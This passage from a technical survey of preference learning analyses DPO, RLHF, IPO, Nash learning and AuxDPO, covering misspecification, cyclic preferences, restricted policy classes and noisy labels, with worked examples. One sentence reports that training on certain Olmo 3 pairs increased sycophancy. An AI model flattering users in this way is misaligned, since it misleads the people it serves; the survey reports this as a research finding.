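best CPA − CPA ≤ √(2(L − L∗)).

On a single pair, the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap between those probabilities by the square root of half the divergence, and a wrong prediction lowers CPA on that pair by at most twice the gap. Averaging over pairs gives the result, which Wills and colleagues present as standard theory applied to DPO. An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees a CPA within about 14 percentage points of the best, and an excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees one within about 1.4 points.

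The inequality does not imply that the score-based predictor with the lowest loss has the highest accuracy. In the 2/3 cycle, DPO gives all three responses equal scores, so every pair is tied and the CPA is 0.5. Ranking the responses A, B, C orders two of the three pairs correctly and raises the CPA to 0.56, but any scores that produce this ranking have a higher loss.

**Triangle-curl.** Write f∗(y₁, y₂) for the true log-odds that judges prefer y₁ to y₂. Triangle-curl is the mean square of its sum around a random triangle:

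I = E[(f∗(y₁, y₂) + f∗(y₂, y₃) + f∗(y₃, y₁))²],

with all three responses independent draws from the distribution that generated the pairs. It is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The scores that come closest to f∗ in squared error are s∗(y), the average log-odds of y against a random response, and the mean squared error they leave is I/3.

The lowest excess loss that a class of score functions can reach is at most

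⅛ · min E[(Δs − Δs∗)²] + I/24,

where Δs is the difference between two responses' scores. The first term shrinks as the class gets better at representing s∗, while the second depends only on the judges. The factor ⅛ comes from the curvature of the logistic loss, which never exceeds ¼. For a lower bound, suppose that all true and predicted choice probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. The excess loss is then at least δ²I/6, however large the network is.

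In the 0.7 example with three equally likely responses, I is 0.16, because three random draws are all different only two times in nine. The true excess is 0.0056, which lies between the lower bound of 0.0015 (at δ = 0.24) and the upper bound of 0.0066. The proof also supports the larger factor δ(1 − δ)/6, which raises the lower bound to 0.0048. The bounds are much looser when preferences are strong, and at δ = 0.01 the upper bound is 2,500 times the lower.

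**Three sources of error.** For neural networks with clipped scores, Wills and colleagues add a term for finite data. If the network minimizes the empirical loss on n labels, then with probability at least 1 − α,

L − L∗ ≤ C(DW)^(−4h/d) + I/24 + 8R + 2M√(log(2/α)/(2n)).

The first term is the capacity error. D and W set the network's depth and width, d is the number of input dimensions, h between 0 and 1 measures the smoothness of s∗, and C is a constant. The second term is the structural error. The last two terms are estimation error, where R measures how well the network can fit random signs and M = log(1 + e^(2B)) for scores clipped to between −B and B. Imperfect training adds error beyond these terms.

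The bound is loose. With h = 1 and d = 1,000, doubling both depth and width lowers the capacity term by only 0.6%. With B = 5, 100,000 labels and α = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.086, thirteen times the structural term in the 0.7 example. The theorem proves that the three errors are separate, but a developer cannot use it to determine which one dominates in a real training run.

The results also rest on several assumptions:

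- Both responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out pairs that match a strong model's response with a weak model's.
- Log-odds have a finite mean square, so no preference is completely certain.
- For the network results, inputs lie in a bounded region and s∗ is smooth and bounded by B.
- The lower bound for networks also requires clipped scores and preference probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1.

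Ordinary DPO does not clip its implicit reward. The theorem's policy also multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(s/β) and normalizes over all responses. A language model cannot compute this normalization, so limits on the real policy class are another source of error.

The paper has no experiments and leaves estimating triangle-curl to future work. Estimation will be hard because most datasets have one label per pair and rarely compare all three pairs in a triangle. Even with 100 labels on each pair, sampling noise alone would give an average squared sum of about 0.14 at probabilities near 0.7, compared with a true value of 0.72 in the example.

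### When comparisons fit by construction

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset rather than from judges. Let P(y, y′) be the probability that a labelled pair has chosen response y and rejected response y′. The data have a Bradley-Terry form if and only if P(y, y′)/P(y′, y) = h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h. This holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, in which case the reward is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses.

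The Olmo 3 pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a small model wrote the rejected one appear to meet this condition. Their triangle sums are zero, and the reward that DPO learns from them is how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response. Training on those pairs increased sycophancy, so a perfect Bradley-Terry fit is no evidence that the labels reflect what people want.

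Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence between the two responses is a warning that Bradley-Terry may fail. Such dependence arises, for example, when someone edits the rejected response into the chosen one. But a test for dependence would give false alarms, because even when a perfect Bradley-Terry judge labels two independent responses, the choice itself makes the winner and loser dependent.

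If preferences don't have a Bradley-Terry form, training converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a synthetic test with 16 items, the learned reward approached this target whether or not the preferences had that form. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for preferences with a Bradley-Terry form, but only to 6.6 points for those without one.

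Dong and colleagues ask whether a richer representation of the responses helps. They split the excess loss into a part due to information the representation discards and a part due to disagreement no score can resolve. In the 2/3 cycle, a representation that can't distinguish A from C hides the cycle, because the merged response ties with B, but the total loss stays the same. In their experiments with synthetic preferences, jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest at an intermediate representation size. More detail cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, since the scoring layer can ignore it. The pattern must therefore come from how they fitted or constrained the reward.

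### Objectives on general preferences

One remedy is to drop scores and optimize preference probabilities directly. IPO does this by maximizing the win rate against a fixed comparison policy, but a policy with a high win rate against that one can still lose to others. If the reference model generates the comparison responses in the earlier 2/3 cycle, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, their win rates are 0.52, 0.45 and 0.53. As β approaches zero, both IPO and DPO converge to always answering C, which loses to B two times in three.

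Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the developer first fits a model that predicts which of two responses judges prefer, then solves the resulting two-player game. Without a KL penalty, the solution gives each response in the cycle a probability of 1/3, and if one response beats all the others, it always gives that response. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion (2.5 at k = 5) for any reference model, KL limit and choice of pairs. In an early experiment on summarization, a Nash-trained model beat an RLHF-trained one 59.8% of the time.

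Solving the game is the difficult part. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves fast convergence for one algorithm, provided that some solution gives every response a positive probability. The cycle meets this condition, but the 0.7 example doesn't because its solution always answers A. The condition is implausible for open-ended text, since the ideal policy would sometimes have to produce gibberish. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds exploration to online training, which removes an exponential factor from the bound on regret (the accumulated shortfall) without a separate preference model. The method beat the RLHF and Nash baselines tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

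Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the log-odds of a preference as a reward difference plus a cyclic term computed from a vector for each response. They prove that an earlier model with only the vectors cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, whatever fixed dimension the vectors have. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model improved accuracy by 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it. Policies trained with it reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2, but their training also used a new schedule that introduces the cyclic term gradually, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling cycles.

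Some developers also need to limit harm. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends IPO to data with separate labels for quality and harm. Its constraint limits how often judges find the policy's responses more harmful than others, which is weaker than limiting the harm itself. The paper bounds both the loss in quality and the violation of this constraint.

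### Doubly robust estimation

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, keep IPO's objective, with the reference model as the opponent, and estimate it more carefully. There are two obvious ways to estimate a policy's win rate from existing pairs. A developer can fit a preference model ĝ and use its predictions, which fails if ĝ is wrong. Or the developer can reweight the observed judgments by w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), which fails if π̂_ref misdescribes the model that generated the responses. The doubly robust estimate combines them. For a pair Y₁ and Y₂, with Z = 1 if the judge chose Y₁ and 0 otherwise, it averages

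½[ĝ(π, Y₁) + ĝ(π, Y₂)] + ½[w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] · [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)],

where ĝ(π, Y) is the predicted probability that a response from the policy beats Y. If ĝ is right, the last bracket averages zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the second part cancels the error in the first.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and judges prefer A with probability 0.8. A policy that always answers A has a true win rate of 0.65 against the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. If the preference model always predicts 0.5, the first part of the estimate is 0.5, and the correction adds the missing 0.15 when the weights are correct. If the developer also mistakenly takes the reference model's probability of A to be 0.8, the correction is only 0.09 and the estimate is 0.59.

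The method, DRPO, maximizes this estimate minus the KL penalty. Its regret, here the gap in win rate to the best policy in the class, is of order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in π̂_ref) × (error in ĝ),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. Two errors of 10% therefore contribute about 1%. The guarantee needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, but it requires π/π_ref to stay below a fixed bound for every policy in the class. A policy that makes each of 100 tokens 10% likelier already has a ratio of about 14,000.

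When Bradley-Terry holds, Xu and colleagues derive regret bounds that include the full reward error for PPO and the full reference error for DPO. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that DRPO's policy is better. The DPO bound also looks pessimistic, because DPO's derivation does not require the reference model to have generated the responses.

The experiments support the estimator more clearly than the training method. In 500 simulations on film reviews, Xu and colleagues estimated the win rate of a DPO-trained model, whose true value was 0.681. The error barely fell beyond 800 pairs when both inputs were wrong. It was much smaller when either input was right, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were.

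Xu and colleagues then trained models for summarization and dialogue, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DRPO clearly beat DPO and PPO on summarization, where the reference model was trained on a different dataset. On dialogue, DRPO with a general preference model did best, while DRPO with a Bradley-Terry model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. Training clips large weights to control their variance, which makes the correction less exact. Xu and colleagues did not test substantially larger models.

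Double robustness also does not change IPO's objective. In the cycle with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy would still converge to C as β approaches zero, even with a perfect estimate.

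## When the model cannot express the true reward

Rafailov and colleagues proved that log-ratios can express every reward function, but their proof assumes that the model can represent every possible policy. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the implicit rewards of the policies it can represent form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions. The true reward almost certainly lies off this surface. DPO can then go wrong even with unlimited labels from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which makes triangle-curl zero.

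### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO estimates in this situation. Let n(y, y′) be the number of times the dataset compares y with y′, p∗ the true probability that judges prefer y, and p_r the probability that a reward function r predicts. The excess loss on a pair is the KL divergence between these two probabilities, so DPO picks the expressible reward that minimizes

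sum over pairs of n(y, y′) · KL(p∗(y, y′) || p_r(y, y′)).

This is a projection of the true reward onto the surface, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if the true reward is realizable, because every term can then be zero at once. Otherwise, fitting one pair better usually means fitting another worse, and the weights determine which pairs DPO fits well.

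### An example with three responses

The example has one prompt and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model is the policy at θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of 1/3 and has an expected reward of 1.

At β = 2, the unrestricted optimum would give the responses probabilities of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. No value of θ achieves this, because the policy class forces the probability of y₃ to be the geometric mean of the other two. The margins depend on θ as follows:

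- The margin of y₁ over y₃ is βθ, and the true reward difference is 1.
- The margin of y₂ over y₃ is −βθ, and the true difference is 2.
- The margin of y₂ over y₁ is −2βθ, and the true difference is 1.

An exact fit would need βθ to equal 1, −2 and −0.5 at once. If one pair dominates the data, DPO fits that pair and misfits the others. The last column below shows the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and the last row shows the best policy in the class by that measure.

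| Most common comparison | θ at β = 2 | Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Expected reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| y₁ with y₃ | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| y₁ with y₂ | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| y₂ with y₃ | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| All equally common | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
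| Two-stage RLHF, true reward | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

When most comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO correctly learns that y₁ is better than y₃. But it can express this only by raising θ, which takes probability away from y₂, the best response. The trained policy is worse than the reference model, and y₂ is its least likely response. When most comparisons are between y₂ and y₃, the expected reward is high, but the policy moves so far from the reference model that its penalized score is also below the reference model's.

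If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. This threshold does not depend on β. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so a lack of variety in that model is not the cause.

### Why two-stage RLHF avoids this

Two-stage RLHF would first fit a reward model, which need not share the policy's limits. If the reward model can represent the rewards 1, 2 and 0, it learns them correctly from any mix of comparisons that connects the three responses. The second stage then searches the policy class for the highest penalized reward. Since the class contains the reference model, which incurs no penalty, the best policy has at least as high a penalized reward as the reference. Its expected reward therefore exceeds the reference model's by at least β times the KL divergence. This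 guarantee assumes an accurate reward model and a successful search.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) derive the gradients of RLHF and DPO. For each pair of responses, RLHF's gradient multiplies ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) by the error in the reward difference, which is the true difference minus the implicit one. It averages over pairs that the current policy would generate. DPO's gradient has the same form, but it averages over pairs in the dataset and measures the error in choice probabilities instead of reward differences. If some policy in the class makes every error zero, both gradients are zero at that policy. Otherwise, the two methods use different weights to trade off the remaining errors.

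### The geometry near the reference model

Gopalan and colleagues study the two methods when β is large, so that the best policy stays close to the reference. The curved surface of expressible rewards is then nearly flat, so its tangent plane is a good approximation. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of log π_ref(y|x) with respect to the network's parameters, one for each response y. A small parameter change Δθ produces the implicit rewards βAᵀΔθ. In the example, A is the single row (1, −1, 0), so the expressible rewards are the multiples of (1, −1, 0).

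For RLHF, they approximate the expected reward to first order and the KL penalty to second order. The optimum of this approximation is

Δθ = (1/β) F⁺ADr∗.

Here r∗ is the vector of true rewards, D is a diagonal matrix of the responses' probabilities under the reference model, and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F = ADAᵀ. With several prompts, D also weights each response by its prompt's frequency. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes as its parameters change. The update is a natural policy gradient step, as used in reinforcement learning, with step size 1/β. In the example, F = 2/3 and ADr∗ = −1/3, so Δθ = −1/(2β). At β = 2 this gives −0.25, compared with the exact optimum of −0.33 in the table.

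RLHF's local solution is also a projection. Its implicit reward, βAᵀΔθ, is the point on the tangent plane closest to r∗ in squared error, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference model. This projection does not depend on the developer's choice of comparisons.

DPO's projection reduces to the same least-squares problem if both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference model and the reward differences are small enough for the sigmoid to be nearly linear. In Gopalan and colleagues' setup, the reference model generates the pairs. A uniform reference would then produce all three pairs equally often, and DPO would improve on the reference. The reversal therefore occurs only when the data's pair frequencies differ sharply from those the reference model would produce. This is common in practice, since many datasets contain responses by other models.

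The formula also shows that RLHF's local solution stays the same if the reward changes by any vector that AD maps to zero. In the example, these vectors have the form (a, a, b). A small change in θ moves probability between y₁ and y₂ and leaves y₃ at about 1/3, so to first order only the difference between the rewards of y₁ and y₂ matters. A comparison of y₁ with y₃ mostly provides information irrelevant to the choice between y₁ and y₂, but DPO can fit that information only by changing θ.

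### Giving the ignored part its own variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. For n pairs, this means 2n extra variables. The loss is

− average of log σ(m + δ_w − δ_l) + λ ‖average of δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)‖²,

where m is DPO's margin. The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the offsets towards combinations that would not affect RLHF's local solution. Training adjusts θ and the offsets together, and afterwards the developer keeps only the policy.

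In the example, offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0) and βθ = −0.5 reproduce the rewards 1, 2 and 0 exactly. Because the fit is now exact, how often each pair appears no longer matters, but the comparisons must still connect all three responses. If the data contained only comparisons of y₁ with y₃, the offsets could account for every label, and θ could take any value.

Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 5 comparisons of y₁ with y₂, 5 of y₂ with y₃ and 50 of y₁ with y₃, then with 10 of each. Their baselines were DPO, IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability. Their results match β = 1, and the last row gives the exact RLHF optimum for that value.

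| Method | θ, unbalanced data | Expected reward | θ, balanced data | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 0.97 | – | – |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |
| RLHF, true reward | −1.00 | 1.42 | −1.00 | 1.42 |

IPO does less damage than DPO on the unbalanced data because it moves the policy less at the same β, but it still moves the policy in the same wrong direction. Changing the loss function does not remove the weighting by comparison counts.

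### How AuxDPO did on language models

In their main experiments, Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. They trained each model either on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general chat preferences, or on 80% of the benchmark they then tested it on. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, which they turned into preference pairs by pairing the correct answer with a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured the accuracy of the answers it generated on MMLU-Pro.

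| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training this model on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its scores in several subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). AuxDPO improved its scores in both.

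Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was measured as how often a model gave the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO changed the three models' accuracy by +14.3%, +14.1% and −8.2% relative to the starting model, in the order listed above, while AuxDPO changed it by +32.4%, +43.3% and +18.4%. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, but IPO beat AuxDPO with Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

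If a limited policy class is the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison while training only the last 25%, 50% or 75% of the network's blocks, only the last block, or a small low-rank adapter. They report that AuxDPO had a significant advantage at the lowest capacities, as the theory predicts. It also did better when every parameter was trainable, where the theory gives less reason to expect a gain.

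The step from the theorem to the implementation is the weak point. The theory lets offsets vary over all possible responses, so many combinations of offsets incur no penalty. The large-model implementation applies the penalty to one batch at a time. The gradients of a handful of responses in a space of 8 billion parameters are almost certainly linearly independent, so the constraint holds exactly only when every offset is zero. Gopalan and colleagues call this the trivial solution and avoid it by adding a small term that rewards larger offsets, with a cap on their size. The trained offsets therefore only partly satisfy the constraint that the theory relies on. Some of the improvement may come from a simpler effect, such as the offsets absorbing labels that the policy would otherwise have to fit. A run without the penalty would help test this.

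A 14-point gain on factual questions is also larger than one would expect from training on general chat preferences, and some of it probably reflects how the model presents its answers. AuxDPO needs much more memory than DPO. When training the 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, most of the GPUs used about 82 GiB each with AuxDPO and 29 GiB with DPO.

### What the large-β analysis leaves out

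Gopalan and colleagues prove that the approximation errors become as small as desired once β is large enough, but they don't say how large β must be for a real network. The accuracy depends on the size of β relative to the reward differences, which are 1 or 2 in the example. At β = 1, the formula is already off by a factor of two: AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, and the exact optimum is about −1. At β = 0.1, a typical value for DPO, the formula gives −5 and the exact optimum is about −20. That gap has little effect on the model's answers, because both policies choose y₂ more than 99% of the time.

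If the rewards are instead 1, 1 and 0, the two good responses are equally good, so the formula gives Δθ = 0, and AuxDPO stays at the reference model with offsets of (1, 1, 0). This is the right answer for large β. But when β is below 1/3, a policy can do better by concentrating on either one of the good responses, since this is the only way to avoid y₃. At β = 0.1, the best policy has a penalized reward of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the reference. An analysis based on the slope at the reference model cannot find this policy, because the slope there is zero.

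### Which class is too small?

Shi and colleagues use these rewards and an equivalent policy class to show that DPO can do worse than RLHF even when all pairs are equally common. The comparison of y₁ with y₂ is a tie and moves θ towards zero, while the comparisons with y₃ push it equally in opposite directions. DPO therefore stays at the reference model for every β.

This is one of four cases in the half of their paper that assumes unlimited data. They measure each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and ask which method does better when the reward model class, the policy class, or both are too small.

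| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π∗ | Both methods reach π∗ | DPO reaches π∗, RLHF may not |
| Policy class too small | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either method can win |

RLHF does worse than DPO when only the reward class is too small. Suppose the rewards are again 1, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only give y₃ the average of the other two rewards. Its best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the second stage returns the reference model, which scores 0.67. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches π∗ and scores 0.96 at β = 0.1. In RLHF, the policy learns from the labels only through the reward model, so it can't learn anything the reward model fails to capture.

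If the reward class and the policy class are both too small, the result depends on how they relate. When the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, RLHF and DPO learn the same reward and end at the same policy. When one class is larger than the other, Shi and colleagues construct some examples where RLHF does better and others where DPO does. Some of these are rather contrived. In the one where a larger reward class makes RLHF do worse than DPO, the difference is about five millionths of a reward unit.

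The paper concludes that, in general, the method with the better learned reward produces the better policy. One of its examples contradicts this if "better" means a better fit to the preferences. In that example, the true rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 1, 1 and 0, the policy class is the restricted one, and RLHF's reward model can only output 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This fits the preferences worse than DPO's constant reward does, because it gives y₁ and y₂ different rewards when their true rewards are equal. But that difference lets the policy move away from y₃, and RLHF scores 0.73 to DPO's 0.67.

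Generating new pairs during training helps in some of these cases. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1 and |θ| at most 2, offline DPO on uniform pairs settles at θ = 0.76, which favours y₁ and gives an expected reward of 15.8. Online DPO, which compares responses from the current policy, samples y₂ less and less often and moves to the limit of θ = 2, where the expected reward is 21.0. But with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, both online and offline DPO stay at the reference model. Shi and colleagues found numerically that online DPO does so even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient approximate RLHF's. That approximation is accurate only when the implicit reward is already close to the true one, and the policy class may be too small to allow this.

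Shi and colleagues argue that, in practice, the policy class is more likely to be too small than the reward class, because a policy must also encode the soft value of every partial response. This would explain why a small reward model can be good enough to train a large policy, as with InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. The argument makes an advantage for RLHF plausible, but it doesn't establish how closely real networks can represent the true reward or the optimal policy.

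### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The true reward was an existing reward model for harmlessness. They weakened the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and the reward class by training only the last block and the output layer of a reward model. They ran each experiment three times.

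RLHF performed better than online DPO when only the policy was restricted, and worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also performed worse when both were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a particularly weak reward model. When neither was restricted, they multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF's advantage grew with the scale. This fits their theory, since online DPO's gradient differs more from RLHF's when reward differences are large.

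The results agree with the theory, but the test is narrow. For stability, the RLHF runs replaced PPO with a squared loss on reward differences between two responses from the current policy. This loss has the same gradient as the penalized objective, up to a constant factor. Online DPO also used pairs from the current policy, with exact choice probabilities in place of sampled labels. When RLHF had the true reward, the two methods therefore differed mainly in the shape of the loss. The experiments provide little evidence about the problem in the first example, where a fixed dataset compares the wrong pairs too often. Freezing half of a network also restricts it in an unknown way, and nobody can check whether the full network contains the ideal policy.

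Shi and colleagues also cite larger experiments by others. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. In the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO beat PPO when PPO used a learned reward model that Shi and colleagues consider weak. The second example is not convincing, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### Limits that come from training

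Even when a network can represent the ideal policy, the way developers train it may prevent it from reaching that policy. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) restrict which policies training can reach, so DPO's substitution of a policy for a reward is no longer exact. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection, arguing that such constraints obscure DPO's supposed equivalence to RLHF with an optimal reward.

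This can happen in the three-response example. Suppose the rewards are again 1, 2 and 0, and the policy now has a separate adjustable score for each response, so it can represent any distribution that gives every response some probability. The comparison counts then don't change the minimum, and with enough training DPO reaches π∗ even if 50 of every 60 comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. But its first gradient step raises the score of y₁ about 3.4 times as much as that of y₂, because y₁ wins far more of the comparisons in the data. A developer who stops early gets a policy that favors y₁. By contrast, the first step of RLHF with the true reward raises only the score of y₂.

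Kong and colleagues respond by deriving DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem, a justification that still holds when training restricts the policy. They also connect the loss to compressive sensing, which recovers signals with few non-zero components from a small number of measurements. Penalties that flatten out for large values are standard in that field, and they interpret DPO as one that adapts to the noise. This gives a separate reason to use the loss, but it does not make DPO and RLHF agree under the same constraint.

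*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* describes a related problem that would remain even if the model had unlimited capacity. DPO applies the same β to every prompt, whether the reference model answers it well or badly. The paper proves that the minimizers of DPO and similar losses sometimes cannot preserve the reference model's performance where it is strong while improving on it elsewhere. A large β preserves the good answers but limits improvement on the bad ones, while a small β allows more improvement but gives the good answers less protection.

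## Few labels and wrong labels

The errors in the last two sections came from the preference model and the policy class, and they would remain even with unlimited data. Real datasets add another kind of error because they have few labels for each pair, and some of those labels record the wrong choice. The effect is easiest to see with a single pair of responses, where DPO estimates only one number, the margin.

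### One pair and ten labels

Suppose ten judges compare two responses and seven pick the first. The DPO loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.7, so the estimated margin is log(7/3) = 0.85. With k votes for one response and n − k for the other, the standard error of this estimate is roughly

√(1/k + 1/(n − k)),

which is 0.69 here. One standard error either way gives margins from 0.16 to 1.54, or preference probabilities from 0.54 to 0.82. The ten judges have established little more than that the first response is probably better.

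At β = 0.1, the estimated difference in log-ratios is 8.5, with a standard error of 6.9. DPO therefore multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by about 4,800, although any factor between 5 and 5 million lies within one standard error. A larger β would shrink the estimate and its standard error in the same proportion, which would limit the damage from a bad estimate without making the estimate more reliable.

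### Unanimous labels

If all ten judges agree, the estimated margin is infinite. The KL penalty then has no effect at any β, as noted in the discussion of IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their main criticism of DPO on this case.

Labels can be unanimous even when the true preference is moderate. If judges prefer the first response with probability 0.8, ten labels all favour it 11% of the time, and three labels all favour it 51% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and it favours the wrong response 20% of the time.

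Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a policy over three responses, A, B and C, on three labels: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The policy trained with DPO always answered A, at every β they tried. The policy trained with IPO stayed near the uniform reference model when β was large. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in real data, where many responses appear only once and half of those lose their only comparison.

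In principle, fitting the reward model in two-stage RLHF can produce the same infinite estimates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe in RLHF because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit and keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty in the second stage is then balanced against finite rewards. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

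### What keeps margins finite in practice

The demonstration trained for 18,000 steps of nine labels each, or 54,000 passes over three labels. Developers usually make only a few passes over a preference dataset, and the difference matters because margins grow slowly. If each step raises a margin in proportion to its gradient weight σ(−m), moving from 5 to 10 takes about 144 times as many steps as moving from 0 to 5. Early stopping therefore limits how far the policy moves, but that distance then depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps, whereas in the theory it is set by β alone.

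Whether the estimated margins are finite also depends on how the network shares parameters across prompts. Suppose the ten labels come from ten different prompts, each with a polite and a curt reply, and the polite reply wins seven times. If the network can adjust only its general politeness, all ten pairs share one margin, which is estimated at 0.85. If it can also adjust each prompt's margin separately, it can fit every label by pushing seven margins towards plus infinity and three towards minus infinity.

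When margins are linear in the parameters, the DPO loss has no finite minimizer if some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair correctly. A model with billions of parameters can almost certainly rank 60,000 pairs correctly. Sharing parameters across pairs helps early in training, when the gradients of similar pairs add up on their common features, but it helps less as the model begins to memorize. Ordinary runs seem to stop well before then, because DPO corrected few of the wrongly ranked pairs in the earlier experiment with Pythia 2.8B.

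IPO avoids the infinity because its target for the difference in log-ratios is finite (5 at β = 0.1). If the true preference probability is 0.8, the target with unlimited labels would be 3, but a single label gives 5 or −5, so the error is large but bounded.

IPO doesn't get more information from the labels, however. For seven wins in ten, it estimates a difference of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.4, so the estimate is 1.4 times its standard error, compared with 1.2 times for DPO.

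IPO's finite target also constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it doesn't determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the IPO and DPO losses unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.01, and β = 0.1. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.0199 and 0.0001 meets IPO's target with a KL divergence of 0.01 from the reference model. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.006 also meets the target, but its KL divergence is 3.8.

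Jiang and colleagues replace the penalty with supervised training on the data used to train the reference model, plus pretraining data. Their preference term still increases as long as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so all the restraint has to come from the supervised terms.

### Divided preferences and flipped labels

So far every label has been an honest report. If 73% of judges prefer the first response, the 27% of labels for the second are correct, and the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for them. A flipped label is different: the judge preferred one response and the dataset records the other. Suppose each label flips independently with probability ε. If p is the true preference probability, the share of labels for the first response is

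p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

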